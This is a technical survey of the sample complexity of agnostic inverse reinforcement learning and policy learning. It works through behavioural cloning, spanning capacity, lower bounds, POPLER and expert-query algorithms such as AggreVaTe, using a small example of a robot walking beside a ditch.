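# The hardness of agnostic inverse reinforcement learning

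## Inverse reinforcement learning when the learner cannot copy the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for learning to act from an expert's demonstrations. The learner infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then searches for a way of acting that scores well on it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to control theory, where it is called inverse optimal control, and to economics, where it is called structural estimation. Economists and cognitive scientists often want the reward function itself. In machine learning, it is usually a means of getting a robot or a car to behave like the expert, since it is often easier to demonstrate good driving than to write down a formula for it.

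Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the learner could copy the expert exactly with enough data. Agnostic IRL drops that assumption. The learner must do as well as it can by choosing from a fixed set of policies that may not include the expert's.

### A small decision problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A finite-horizon MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state-action pair, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

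In this example, a robot has to walk three steps along a path beside a ditch, so H = 3. Its three possible states are on the edge of the path, on the inner side of the path, and in the ditch, and it starts on the edge. The actions are *straight*, *in* and *out*. From the edge, *straight* keeps the robot on the edge, *in* moves it to the inner side and *out* drops it into the ditch. From the inner side, *out* moves it to the edge, and the other two actions leave it where it is. No action gets it out of the ditch. Each step earns a reward of 1/3 if it ends on the path and 0 if it ends in the ditch.

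A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The expert policy, π_E, always goes straight. Its value, the expected total reward of an episode, is 1. The wobbling policy goes straight on the edge with probability 0.9 and steps out with probability 0.1. It is still on the path after one, two and three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so its value is a third of their sum, about 0.813. The inside policy steps in at once and then walks straight along the inner side. Its value is also 1.

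The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking that action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. At the first step, the expert's Q-value is 1 for *straight*, 1 for *in* and 0 for *out*. At the last step, the Q-value of *straight* is 1/3, because only one step's reward remains.

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair at each step. At step two, the wobbling policy is on the edge and goes straight with probability 0.81, is on the edge and steps out with probability 0.09, and is already in the ditch with probability 0.1. The policy's value is the sum, over all steps and pairs, of each frequency times the reward for that pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under any reward.

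The policy class, Π, is the set of policies the learner may choose from. In practice, it might be every policy that a given neural network architecture can represent. In the robot example, Π contains only the wobbling policy and the inside policy.

The rewards of 1/3 keep the robot's total at or below 1, which is the convention here and in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023), the source of the main lower bound. Many papers, including *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), instead allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach H. An error bound that grows with H² on their scale grows only with H when the total is at most 1, so results can appear to disagree when only their units differ.

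### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning. The learner treats the demonstrations as labelled data, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and picks the policy in Π that best predicts the labels. The learner needs no reward function and no interaction with the environment.

In the robot example, the expert visits only the edge, so the demonstrations cover only the edge. On the edge, the wobbling policy agrees with the expert nine times in ten, and the inside policy never does. Cloning therefore chooses the wobbling policy, which has a value of 0.813, even though the inside policy is exactly as good as the expert.

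The wobbling policy also suffers from compounding errors. A cloned policy that slips early reaches states the demonstrations did not cover, so it slips again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the learner drifting into less and less familiar states and becoming less accurate. The ditch is an extreme case, because after one slip the robot stays there for the rest of the episode. If the path has H steps and the policy steps off it with probability ε at each one, the gap to the expert is roughly εH/2 as long as εH is small. With 100 steps and a slip rate of one in a thousand, the gap is about 0.049. A robot that could climb straight back onto the path would lose only about 0.001.

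With rewards of up to 1 per step, the same loss grows with H², which is the "quadratic" compounding that cloning is known for. The standard bound multiplies the range of the total reward by the horizon and by the cloned policy's error rate on expert states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do better than this when Π contains the expert. If the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's action, and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the horizon only through the complexity of Π.

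These positive results do not carry over to a policy class that lacks the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares policies by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, over whole episodes. It gives cases in which the best policy in the class is within ε² of the expert, yet cloning with the logarithmic loss returns a policy whose distance from the expert is of order ε²H, capped at a constant, however many demonstrations it uses.

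### Imitation as a game over rewards

IRL evaluates a policy by what it achieves, so it can distinguish harmless disagreements with the expert from ruinous ones. However, the learner isn't given the reward function, only a class R of candidates. For a car, R might include functions that reward keeping to the middle of the lane and obeying the speed limit.

Write J(π, r) for the value of policy π when r supplies the rewards. The learner then tries to solve

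min over π in Π, max over r in R, of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r).

This can be read as a game in which an adversary picks the reward from R that maximizes the gap between the expert's performance and the learner's, and the learner picks the policy that minimizes this worst-case gap. If the true reward is in R, the true gap cannot exceed the worst-case gap, so a small worst-case gap guarantees that the learner performs nearly as well as the expert. The learner never has to identify the true reward. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) showed that a large family of earlier imitation algorithms fits this kind of game, and that matching the expert on rewards avoids quadratic compounding of errors. The learner runs its own policies during training, so the consequences of its mistakes lower its score there.

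The standard algorithm alternates between a reward update and a policy update. Suppose R contains two rewards for the robot. The dry reward, which is the true one, gives 1/3 for each step that ends on the path. The inner reward gives 1/3 for each step that ends on the inner side. The learner starts with the wobbling policy.

In the reward update, the learner runs its current policy and compares its total reward with the expert's. The expert scores 0.187 higher under the dry reward, and both score 0 under the inner reward, so the update selects the dry reward because it gives the larger gap. In the policy update, the learner selects the policy in Π with the highest value under the dry reward, which is the inside policy.

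The second round compares the expert with the average of the learner's policies so far. The gap under the dry reward has halved to about 0.094, and under the inner reward the learner is now ahead. The update selects the dry reward again, the learner picks the inside policy again, and the average gap keeps shrinking towards zero, so IRL ends up with the policy that cloning rejected. Practical versions use the same loop but change the reward more gradually to keep the two players from cycling.

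This good outcome depends on R. Suppose we add a third reward to R that gives 1/3 for each step ending on the edge. The expert scores 1 on it and the inside policy scores 0, so the inside policy now has a worst-case gap of 1. The wobbling policy's worst-case gap is only 0.187, so it is now the better choice in the game. A larger R protects the learner against more possible true rewards, but it also rules out more policies that could substitute for the expert.

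The policy update is trivial when there are only two policies to compare, but in general, finding the best policy for a reward is a complete RL problem, and the learner faces a new one in every round. It can evaluate the current reward at any state it reaches, but it does not know which sequence of actions leads to high-reward states. For example, if the learner goes left or right at each of 30 steps in a tree, there are over a billion leaves. If only one leaf has a nonzero reward and each episode visits one leaf, a visit to an empty leaf gives no hint about where to look next. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the learned reward creates this problem by putting a spurious +1 on a random leaf, and the learner then has to search the tree for it in the RL step.

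In 2023, Swamy and colleagues used the tree to prove that, with A actions available at each step, the standard loop can need on the order of A^H interactions with the environment before it finds a policy competitive with the expert. They call the approach counter-intuitive because it reduces the fairly easy problem of imitation to repeatedly solving a hard one. Their theorem is about the loop, however. The imitation task in their tree is easy because the expert always goes left, Π contains the policy that always goes left, and one demonstration is enough to identify it. This is also why starting training episodes from states the expert visited can save so much exploration. When Π does not contain the expert's policy, the learner may not be able to avoid the exploration this way.

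### When the expert lies outside the policy class

The expert policy is realizable if it is in Π, and the problem is misspecified if it is not. Here these terms always refer to Π, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to the class of rewards. In that paper, the problem is well-specified if some reward in the class has a slightly randomised optimal policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of episodes.

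Misspecification is common, often because the learner has different information or a different body from the expert, rather than because data is scarce. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a human driver who reads hand gestures at a junction that the car's sensors cannot make out. The driver waits or goes depending on the gesture, but both situations look the same to the car, so no policy available to it can do what the driver does. Developers of walking robots face the same problem when they train an expert in simulation with information that the real robot will not have. A humanoid robot also cannot reproduce a person's movements exactly because its limbs and joints are different, and even two robots of the same model come to differ through wear and small manufacturing faults.

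The learner may also be smaller than the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give the example of distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Their experiments deliberately created this mismatch by giving learners narrower neural networks than the expert's. Limited memory can also prevent copying, as when the expert acts on the full history but the learner's policy depends only on the current state.

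"Agnostic" is a weaker condition than "misspecified" because the learner assumes nothing about whether Π contains the expert or an optimal policy. A guarantee for agnostic learning must therefore hold in the misspecified case, and one misspecified counterexample is enough to refute it. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, the workshop paper that preceded the 2025 one, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a setting that also assumes nothing about the structure of the MDP.

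Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the gap between the expert and the learned policy into three kinds of error. Optimisation error comes from imperfect search within Π, as when a learner returns the wobbling policy although the inside policy was available. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. One demonstration is enough for the robot, because its expert does the same thing in every episode, but a driver may go weeks without meeting a particular kind of junction. Misspecification error arises because Π does not contain π_E, and it would remain even with a perfect search and unlimited demonstrations.

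The size of this remainder depends on whether we measure behaviour or reward. A learner that must choose from Π can match the expert's behaviour no more closely than the closest policy in Π does, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. But the remainder can be zero when measured by reward. The robot's Π does not contain the expert, yet the inside policy earns as much as the expert under the true reward. A misspecified class may therefore still contain an excellent policy, but it is hard to find when the expert's actions no longer show which policy it is.

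The central result, proved by Jia and colleagues, is a lower bound on the number of queries that search requires. For any horizon H and any number C up to 2^H, there exist a class of C policies, an expert outside it and a set of MDPs such that any learner needs on the order of C queries to come within 1/4 of the optimal value. This holds whether the learner queries a simulator of the environment or an expert who answers with exact Q-values. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues applied this bound to IRL, where the learner has only demonstrations, and concluded that without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee success with a number of interactions polynomial in H.

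The significance of the 1/4 depends on the reward scale. The total reward in these MDPs never exceeds 1, so they are valid examples whether the convention caps totals at 1 or at H. When the cap is 1, a learner that misses the target loses more than a quarter of the maximum possible reward. The hardness therefore does not seem to come from demanding great precision, as one might suspect on a scale where totals can reach H.

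## Searching a policy class without an expert

In the policy update of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner searches Π for the policy that does best under the current reward. We can study that search by itself if we remove the expert and give the learner the true reward at every step as it acts in an unknown MDP. Jia and colleagues count the learner as successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best value in Π. Since this is agnostic learning, every policy in Π may be bad, and the learner then only has to do about as well as the best of them.

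The amount of interaction the search needs depends on the learner's access to the environment. With a generative model, which is a simulator, the learner can choose any state and action and get back a next state and a reward. With online access, the learner starts each episode in a state the environment chooses and, for H steps, must continue from whatever state its last action led to. H simulator calls can imitate one episode, so online learning is never easier than learning with a simulator, up to a factor of H.

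### One example for every hypothesis

Supervised learning is the special case with one step, two actions and a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. Suppose Π contains 2^30 classifiers, or about a billion. By a standard calculation, about 4,900 labelled examples are enough to find, with 95% probability, a classifier whose error rate is within 0.1 of the best. This is enough because the learner can score every classifier on every example. The learner can go wrong only if a bad classifier scores as well as the best one by chance, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the sample grows. The number of examples needed therefore grows with log|Π| rather than with |Π|.

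The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* contrasts this with open-loop policies, which fix all H actions in advance and ignore the state. With two actions and 30 steps, there are again 2^30 policies, so log|Π| is the same. But in the 30-step binary tree described earlier, where only one leaf has a reward, each episode tests a single policy. After a million episodes, the learner has about a one in a thousand chance of having found the reward.

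The difference is that a label gives the learner the reward for both actions, while in RL the learner sees the reward only for the action it took. A different first action would also have led to a different state, with different choices from then on.

### Three simple methods

Importance sampling can recover some of the lost information. The learner runs n episodes, choosing every action uniformly at random. To estimate the value of a deterministic policy, it keeps the episodes in which the random actions agreed with that policy at every step, adds up their total rewards, multiplies by A^H, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps, and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average because random actions agree with the policy for a whole episode with probability 1/A^H. The learner can reuse the same episodes for every policy in Π, so the number of episodes it needs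 depends on the size of Π only through log|Π|, as in supervised learning. However, the variance can be as large as A^H, and the learner needs on the order of A^H log|Π|/ε² episodes. With two actions, an average of one episode in eight is useful for a given policy if episodes have three steps, and about one in a billion if they have 30.

The learner can also run every policy in Π about 1/ε² times and keep the one with the highest average reward. This takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is the obvious method for the robot by the ditch, which had only two policies, but it is infeasible when Π contains every policy that a neural network can represent.

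In tabular learning, the learner ignores Π and estimates where each action leads from each state and what reward it earns. It then computes a policy that is nearly optimal for the whole MDP, and therefore at least nearly as good as any policy in Π. With S states, this takes about HSA/ε² episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This works on a small grid but not when the state is a camera image, because the learner may never see the same image twice.

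If the learner uses whichever method needs the fewest episodes, it needs roughly min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² of them. Jia and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order, which they credit to Krishnamurthy and others (2016) and call a no-free-lunch theorem for RL. Under this bound, no learner can do better for some policy classes, even with a generative model. All three methods can fail together, as in the 30-step tree, where A^H and |Π| are both 2^30 and SA is about twice that. The factor 1/ε² appears when rewards are noisy, because telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

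### Spanning capacity

The no-free-lunch bound concerns the worst policy classes, and others can be far easier. Jia and colleagues give the example of singleton policies. With two actions, 0 and 1, each policy plays 1 in one state and 0 in all others. If there are enough states, min(A^H, |Π|, SA) is 2^H, but a learner needs only about H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

In any episode, a singleton policy plays 1 at most once and 0 at every other step. So instead of trying random sequences of actions, the learner can choose at random among H + 1 policies: one that always plays 0, and one for each step that plays 1 at that step, whatever the state, and 0 otherwise. These cover every action sequence a singleton policy can produce, so the importance weight falls from 2^H to H + 1.

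Spanning capacity makes this idea precise. We assume that each state belongs to one step of the episode, so the states form H layers. In a deterministic MDP, where each action in each state always has the same result, we can count the state-action pairs in one layer that at least one policy in Π reaches. The spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest such count over all layers and all deterministic MDPs with the given states, actions and horizon. It depends only on Π, since the definition already takes the worst case over environments.

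A singleton policy follows the path of the policy that always plays 0 until it reaches its own state, where it plays 1 and leaves the path. From then on it plays 0, so its new path never splits again. At most one new path can leave at each step, so layer h contains at most h departed paths plus the original one. The last layer therefore contains at most H + 1 reachable pairs, and an MDP that keeps all the paths apart reaches this number. For open-loop policies in a full binary tree, every path splits at every step, so the last layer has 2^H reachable pairs. With H = 30, the capacity is 31 for singleton policies and about a billion for open-loop policies.

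C(Π) never exceeds A^H, |Π| or SA, but it can be much smaller than all of them. It depends less on the number of policies than on how a policy's choice at one step constrains its choices at other steps. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows this by letting each singleton policy pick a separate special state for each step. This change increases the logarithm of the class size by a factor of at most H, but raises the capacity from H + 1 to 2^H.

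This is a problem for policy classes used in practice. Li points out that linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features and take the highest, have exponentially large spanning capacity. Adding policies to a class cannot reduce its capacity, so a neural network that can represent those linear policies also has exponentially large spanning capacity.

### Hidden rewards and sampled trees

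Jia and colleagues proved that spanning capacity determines how many samples agnostic learning needs with a generative model. Their lower bound holds for every policy class, not just the worst ones.

Suppose that, in the layer of the deterministic MDP where policies from Π reach C(Π) different state-action pairs, one of those pairs has a reward of 1 and every other pair has a reward of 0. Even a learner that knows all the transitions does not know which pair has the reward. Each episode passes through only one pair in that layer, and each simulator call reveals the reward of only one pair, so the learner needs on the order of C(Π) episodes or calls. If the rewards are noisy and one pair is only slightly better than the rest, the problem is the same as finding the best arm of a bandit with C(Π) arms, which takes on the order of C(Π) log(1/δ)/ε² samples.

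The upper bound uses an adapted version of the trajectory tree method, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999. The learner draws a starting state and calls the simulator once for each action that some policy in Π would take there. It repeats this at each resulting state until it has sampled every state-action pair that a policy in Π can reach in the tree. The finished tree is a small deterministic MDP with at most H·C(Π) pairs. The learner can run every policy in Π on it without further calls, and each policy's result is correct on average. The learner builds about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² such trees and returns the policy with the highest average result. This takes on the order of H·C(Π) log(|Π|/δ)/ε² calls, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of about H log|Π|.

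A sampled tree thus serves the same purpose as a labelled example, because it can be used to test every policy at once. But a tree can require many simulator calls. With 30 steps, it takes at most 495 for the singleton policies and more than two billion for the open-loop policies.

Spanning capacity is a worst case over environments, so the learner's actual MDP may be much easier to cover. But Li proved that in general a learner cannot take advantage of this, even with a generative model.

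### When the learner cannot go back

The tree method requires trying several actions from the same state. If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, an online learner can do this by repeating the actions that led there, and Jia and colleagues obtain the same bounds as before. If transitions are random and the state space is huge, the learner may never see a state again.

They proved that this makes online learning strictly harder. For every sufficiently large H, every whole number ℓ from 2 to H, and a range of small ε, there is a class of about 1/ε^ℓ policies whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2). An online learner needs on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes for this class, or 2^(H/3) if that is smaller. This rules out any general bound that is polynomial in C(Π), H and 1/ε, because if 1/ε has exponent k in the bound, the lower bound with ℓ = k + 1 exceeds it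 when ε is small enough. With ε = 2^(−√H) and ℓ = √H, for example, the capacity is at most 2^(O(√H log H)), but the number of episodes is exponential in H.

The proof uses combination locks. A lock has H steps, with a good state and a bad state at each step. The correct action in a good state leads to the next good state. A wrong action leads to the bad states, and there is no way back. Taking the correct action in the last good state earns a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and every other ending earns it with probability 1/2.

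A single lock of this kind would be easy to open, because the learner would notice when it fell into the bad chain and could work out the combination step by step. The construction prevents this with an MDP that contains 2^(2H) locks and picks one at random for each episode. Within each lock, the good state at each step is also picked at random from two, so the learner cannot tell the two apart on a first visit. With 30 steps there are over 10^18 locks, and a learner that plays a million episodes has less than one chance in a million of seeing any lock twice.

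So the learner has to rely on the final reward, a very weak signal. One policy in Π has the correct combinations, but they matter in only a fraction of order ε of the locks. In all the others, transitions and rewards are purely random. The policies that do anything distinctive in a given lock also all use different sequences of actions there, so an episode tests at most one of them, and the learner ends up testing policies more or less one at a time. Jia and colleagues used a probabilistic argument to show that a class with these properties and a small spanning capacity exists, but left an explicit construction open.

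The theorem applies only at high accuracy. In Li's version, which has exact constants, ε must be below 1/(100H), and the learner's target is ε/16. The theorem does not show that online learning is harder than learning with a simulator when the learner only needs to come within, say, a tenth of the best value. Li (2026) also recalls in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* that starting some episodes from a well-spread reset distribution does not make agnostic learning sample-efficient.

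### Sunflowers and POPLER

In the lock construction, any two policies can differ in a huge number of states, so episodes run for one policy provide little information about another. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for a condition under which policies differ in a more orderly way, and called it the sunflower property.

A policy class Π is a (K, D)-sunflower if it has a core of at most K policies, which need not belong to Π, and each policy π in Π has a list of at most D special states that together meet one condition. Every stretch of an episode that π could produce must either be one that some core policy could also produce, or pass through one of π's special states after the stretch's first state.

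For example, let Π contain every policy that plays 1 in at most two states and 0 everywhere else. The core can be the H + 1 policies used for the singletons, and a policy's special states are those where it plays 1. Outside its special states, the policy plays only 0, like the core policy that always plays 0. In a stretch that begins in a special state, the policy plays 1 and then 0s until the next special state, like the core policy for the step at which the stretch begins. So K = H + 1 and D = 2.

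Their algorithm, POPLER, uses this to estimate each policy's value from short stretches. The learner first runs randomly chosen core policies from the start. For each π in Π, it reweights these episodes to estimate how likely π is to get from the start to each of its special states without passing through another, and how much reward it would collect on the way. The weights are at most K, instead of A^H for purely random actions.

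If π seems to reach one of its special states with probability above ε/(6D), the learner collects a new batch of episodes that follow π to that state and then switch to a random core policy, to learn what happens on the next stretch. The learner repeats this until no policy reaches an unexplored special state that often. It then chains the stretches together to compute a value for every policy in Π, and returns the best policy. Ignoring the remaining special states causes an error of order ε, because each policy has at most D of them and reaches each with probability at most of order ε/D. A small spanning capacity limits the number of extra batches because it limits how many states the policies in Π can easily reach.

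Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most of order

(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C(Π)/ε⁴) · K² · log(|Π|/δ).

For the class with two special states, this grows as H⁵/ε⁴, which is no longer exponential in the horizon. But with 30 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula still gives about 300 times as many episodes as plain importance sampling. POPLER needs fewer episodes only from around 40 steps, if we ignore the constants that both bounds hide. Importance sampling with random actions is an extreme case of the same idea, with a core of A^H policies and no special states. Tabular learning is the opposite extreme, in which every state is special.

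POPLER needs both a small spanning capacity and a sunflower with small K and D. The locks show that a small spanning capacity alone is not enough. The binary tree shows that the sunflower property alone is not enough either. Suppose Π has one policy for each path from the root to a leaf, which follows that path and plays 0 in every state off it. The policy that always plays 0 is a sufficient core, and each policy's special states are the H states on its path, so K = 1 and D = H. But the policies together reach all 2^H state-action pairs in the last layer, so the hidden-reward argument applies.

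Nobody has yet found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for online learning. Li asks whether some version of the sunflower property is necessary, and whether a small spanning capacity at least guarantees a bound of the form 1/ε^O(log C(Π)), which would be close to what the locks require. The note *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning* lists the second question as still open in March 2026. It also reports a polynomial bound for classes in which a policy's choices at different steps are independent, although the proof is in an unpublished supplement. If that bound holds, the remaining difficulty is with classes that link choices across steps, such as neural networks that use the same weights at every step.

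## Kinds of expert help, and why they suffice when the class contains the expert

The learners in the previous section searched Π using only rewards, and for neural networks that search can take exponentially many episodes. In practice, a person or a program can often do the task already. Jia and colleagues therefore let the learner consult an expert as well as act in the environment, and asked whether it would still need exponentially many episodes.

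The learner's policy now has to come within ε of the expert's value, rather than of the best value in Π. The expert does not have to be optimal. A learner counts as efficient if the numbers of episodes and expert queries it uses are both polynomial in A, H, log|Π|, 1/ε and 1/δ, however large the spanning capacity is.

### Values, actions and demonstrations

| Kind of help | What the learner sends | What comes back | Cost of simulating it with the kind above |
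|---|---|---|---|
| Expert value oracle | A state and an action | The expert's exact Q-value for that pair | |
| Expert action oracle | A state | The expert's action in that state | A value queries |
| Demonstration | Only a request for one | The states and actions of one episode run by the expert | H action queries and H environment steps |

A value oracle might be a program that plays out the rest of the task in a simulator. Action oracles are more common. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person supply the steering in a racing game and a near-optimal planner supply the moves in Super Mario Bros.

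To simulate an action query, the learner asks for the Q-value of each of the A actions in the state and picks the highest. This gives the expert's action only if the expert also picks the action with the highest of its own Q-values, and in a finite-horizon MDP an expert that always does so is optimal from every state. The learner also has to know how the expert breaks ties. At the first step of the path beside the ditch, the expert's Q-value is 1 for both *straight* and *in*, so the learner cannot tell from the values alone that the expert goes straight. If the expert stepped into the ditch at the last step, the values there would still be 1/3 for *straight* and 0 for *out*. The learner would wrongly conclude that the expert goes straight, although going straight would earn the learner more.

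The learner can also use action queries to approximate a value query by acting in the environment. It takes the action in question, asks the expert what to do at every later step and does it, and adds up the rewards. Each run uses up to H − 1 action queries and gives one noisy estimate of the Q-value, and the learner needs about 1/ε² runs to get within ε. This method also requires the learner to see the rewards, which are hidden in IRL.

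A learner can simulate a demonstration with action queries by starting an episode and, at each step, asking for the expert's action and taking it. With two actions and 51 steps, this takes 51 action queries, or 102 value queries, plus 51 steps in the environment. But demonstrations cannot replace action queries in general, because the learner does not choose the states. The robot's expert never enters the ditch, so no number of demonstrations will show what it would do there. If an expert visits some state in one episode out of a million, the learner needs a million demonstrations on average to see an action that an action oracle would give at once.

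### Why the learner needs both the expert and the environment

Without access to the expert, the learner needs on the order of C(Π) samples, where C(Π) is the spanning capacity. Jia and colleagues point out that a learner with no access to the environment needs on the order of SA queries, because it does not know where actions lead and so has to learn what to do in every state.

For example, suppose an episode lasts one step, there are a million possible starting states, and in each state just one of ten actions earns a reward. A learner that has never run an episode does not know which starting states occur, so it has to find the right action in nearly all of them, using up to nine value queries for each. If the environment always starts in the same state, the learner can find that state by running one episode and then solve the task with at most nine queries.

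Knowing that Π contains the expert does not always help a learner that cannot act. Suppose Π is the class of singleton policies, each of which plays 1 in only one state. When the learner sees the expert play 0 in some state, it rules out only one policy, so it may have to ask about almost every state.

The two sources are much more powerful together. In the 30-step tree with a single rewarded leaf, 30 action queries to an expert who knows the path reduce the number of episodes needed from about a billion to one.

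### AggreVaTe

The tree is easy because the learner can follow the expert's advice. Usually the learner has to produce a policy that works without the expert, in states it may not have asked about. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"), an algorithm that does this with value queries.

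In their version, the learner runs its current policy up to a randomly chosen step, tries an action there, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode. The total cost from that step on is an estimate of the expert's value for the action. Ross and Bagnell use costs rather than rewards, which only changes the sign. The learner adds this example to its data, fits a new policy to all the data collected, and repeats the process with that policy. It uses its own policy to reach the states because it will have to act in those states without the expert. Keeping the old data stops it from alternating between policies that each do well only on the latest batch.

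With an exact value oracle, the expert does not need to take over. Li gives a version for a finite class, in which every policy in Π starts with the same weight. Each of T rounds then has four steps:

1. Choose one of the H steps of the episode at random.
2. Act in the environment until that step. Before each action, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and do what it would do.
3. In the state reached, ask the oracle for the Q-values of all A actions.
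4. Multiply the weight of each policy by e^(ηQ), where Q is the value of the action that this policy would take in the state, and η is √(8 log|Π|/T).

At the end, the learner returns a policy that picks one of the T sets of weights at random at the start of each episode and uses it throughout. The learner gets information about the environment's rewards only from the oracle's answers.

Suppose the robot's class Π consists of the expert policy, the inside policy and a policy that always plays *out*, and that T = 100, so η is about 0.30. If the first query is about the starting state, the first two policies each score 1 and the third scores 0. The probability of the third policy falls from 1/3 to about 0.27, and after 20 such queries it is about 0.001. The algorithm doesn't separate the expert policy from the inside policy at this state, but this doesn't matter because they have the same value.

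### The performance difference lemma

AggreVaTe scores policies one state at a time, as if the expert took over after each action. A classical identity, the performance difference lemma, shows that these scores still account for how the learner's mistakes add up when it acts alone for the whole episode.

Write J(π) for the value of π under the true reward and Q_E for the expert's Q-value. For any policy π,

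J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over h from 1 to H of the average of Q_E(s, π_E(s)) − Q_E(s, π(s)),

where the average at step h is over the states s that π visits at that step. If a policy is random, Q_E(s, π(s)) stands for the average over its actions.

Ross and Bagnell's proof compares a series of mixed policies. Policy h follows π for the first h steps and the expert from then on, so policy 0 is the expert and policy H is π. Policies h − 1 and h both follow π until step h, so they reach the same distribution of states there. They can choose different actions at that step, and both follow the expert afterwards. The difference between their values is therefore the average of Q_E(s, π_E(s)) − Q_E(s, π(s)) over the states π reaches at step h. When we add up these differences over h, the intermediate values cancel, leaving J(π_E) − J(π).

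The wobbling policy provides a check. At the first step, it is on the edge. It steps out with probability 0.1, which loses a value of 1, so the average loss is 0.1. At the second step, it is still on the edge with probability 0.9, and stepping out loses 2/3, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.06. At the third step, the average loss is 0.81 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.027. In the ditch, every action has value 0, so the policy can lose nothing more. The total is 0.187, which equals the gap between the expert's value of 1 and the wobbling policy's 0.813.

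The average is over the states that the learner visits, whereas demonstrations show the states that the expert visits, so AggreVaTe has to act in the environment.

### Where the proof uses realizability

Let G_t(π) be the average of Q_E(s, π(s)) over the states that the learner visits in round t, with the step chosen at random. Write ρ_t for the learner's own way of acting in that round. The lemma then becomes

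J(π_E) − J(ρ_t) = H · [G_t(π_E) − G_t(ρ_t)].

So the learner does nearly as well as the expert if its average score over the T rounds is close to the expert's. The weights guarantee something similar. By a standard result on exponential weights, the learner's average score is at most √(log|Π|/(2T)) below that of the best single policy in Π, chosen with hindsight. This holds even if an adversary picks the states, which is important because the states change whenever the weights do. The learner sees only one random state per round rather than the full average, and Li's proof allows up to 4√(log(|Π|/δ)/T) for that. If r is the sum of these two errors, then

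average of G_t(ρ_t) ≥ (largest average of G_t(π) for any π in Π) − r.

The proof still has to get from the best policy in Π to the expert, and this is the line that uses realizability:

largest average of G_t(π) for any π in Π ≥ average of G_t(π_E), because π_E is in Π.

Together, these lines show that the learner's average gap to the expert is at most H·r. Since r shrinks like √(log(|Π|/δ)/T), the gap falls to ε after on the order of H² log(|Π|/δ)/ε² rounds. Li writes the realizability line as an equality, which is correct for an optimal expert. For any other expert, some policy in Π may score higher, but the proof requires only the inequality.

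Everything else in the argument holds for any finite class. If π_E is not in Π, the last line can fail, and the bound gets an extra term equal to H times the amount by which the best policy in Π falls short of the expert on the states the learner visited. Ross and Bagnell's original theorem has a term of this kind, and no amount of data removes it. Their theorem is unusual in covering this case. According to *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, most provably efficient methods that query an expert assume either that Π contains the expert or that the learner has a class of functions containing the true rewards or values.

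### The size of the bound

Jia and colleagues state the realizable guarantee as

A²H²/ε² · log(|Π|/δ)

episodes and the same number of oracle calls, up to a constant. Li's later version needs only H²/ε² · log(|Π|/δ) episodes, with A calls in each. A factor of A² can arise if the learner asks about only one random action per episode. It then has to multiply the answer by A to keep its estimates correct on average, so the scores range up to A instead of 1, and the standard bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the range.

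Suppose there are two actions, 51 steps and 2^50 policies, with ε = 1/4 and δ = 0.1. Then log(|Π|/δ) is about 37 and A²H²/ε² is 4 × 2,601 × 16 = 166,464. With the constant set to one, the bound is about 6.15 million episodes and the same number of queries. Li's version gives about 1.5 million episodes and 3.1 million queries, or about 34 million and 68 million if we keep the constants in the proof.

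These are large numbers for a human expert, though not for a program. Without an expert, the learner could need on the order of 2^50 episodes, or about 10^15, if the spanning capacity is as large as the class. At a thousand episodes a second, six million take less than two hours and 2^50 take over 35,000 years. Squaring the size of the class, to 2^100 policies, only raises the bound with the expert to about 12 million. For short tasks, though, the expert may not be worth using. With two actions, importance sampling needs fewer episodes than the expert bound until the horizon reaches eight steps.

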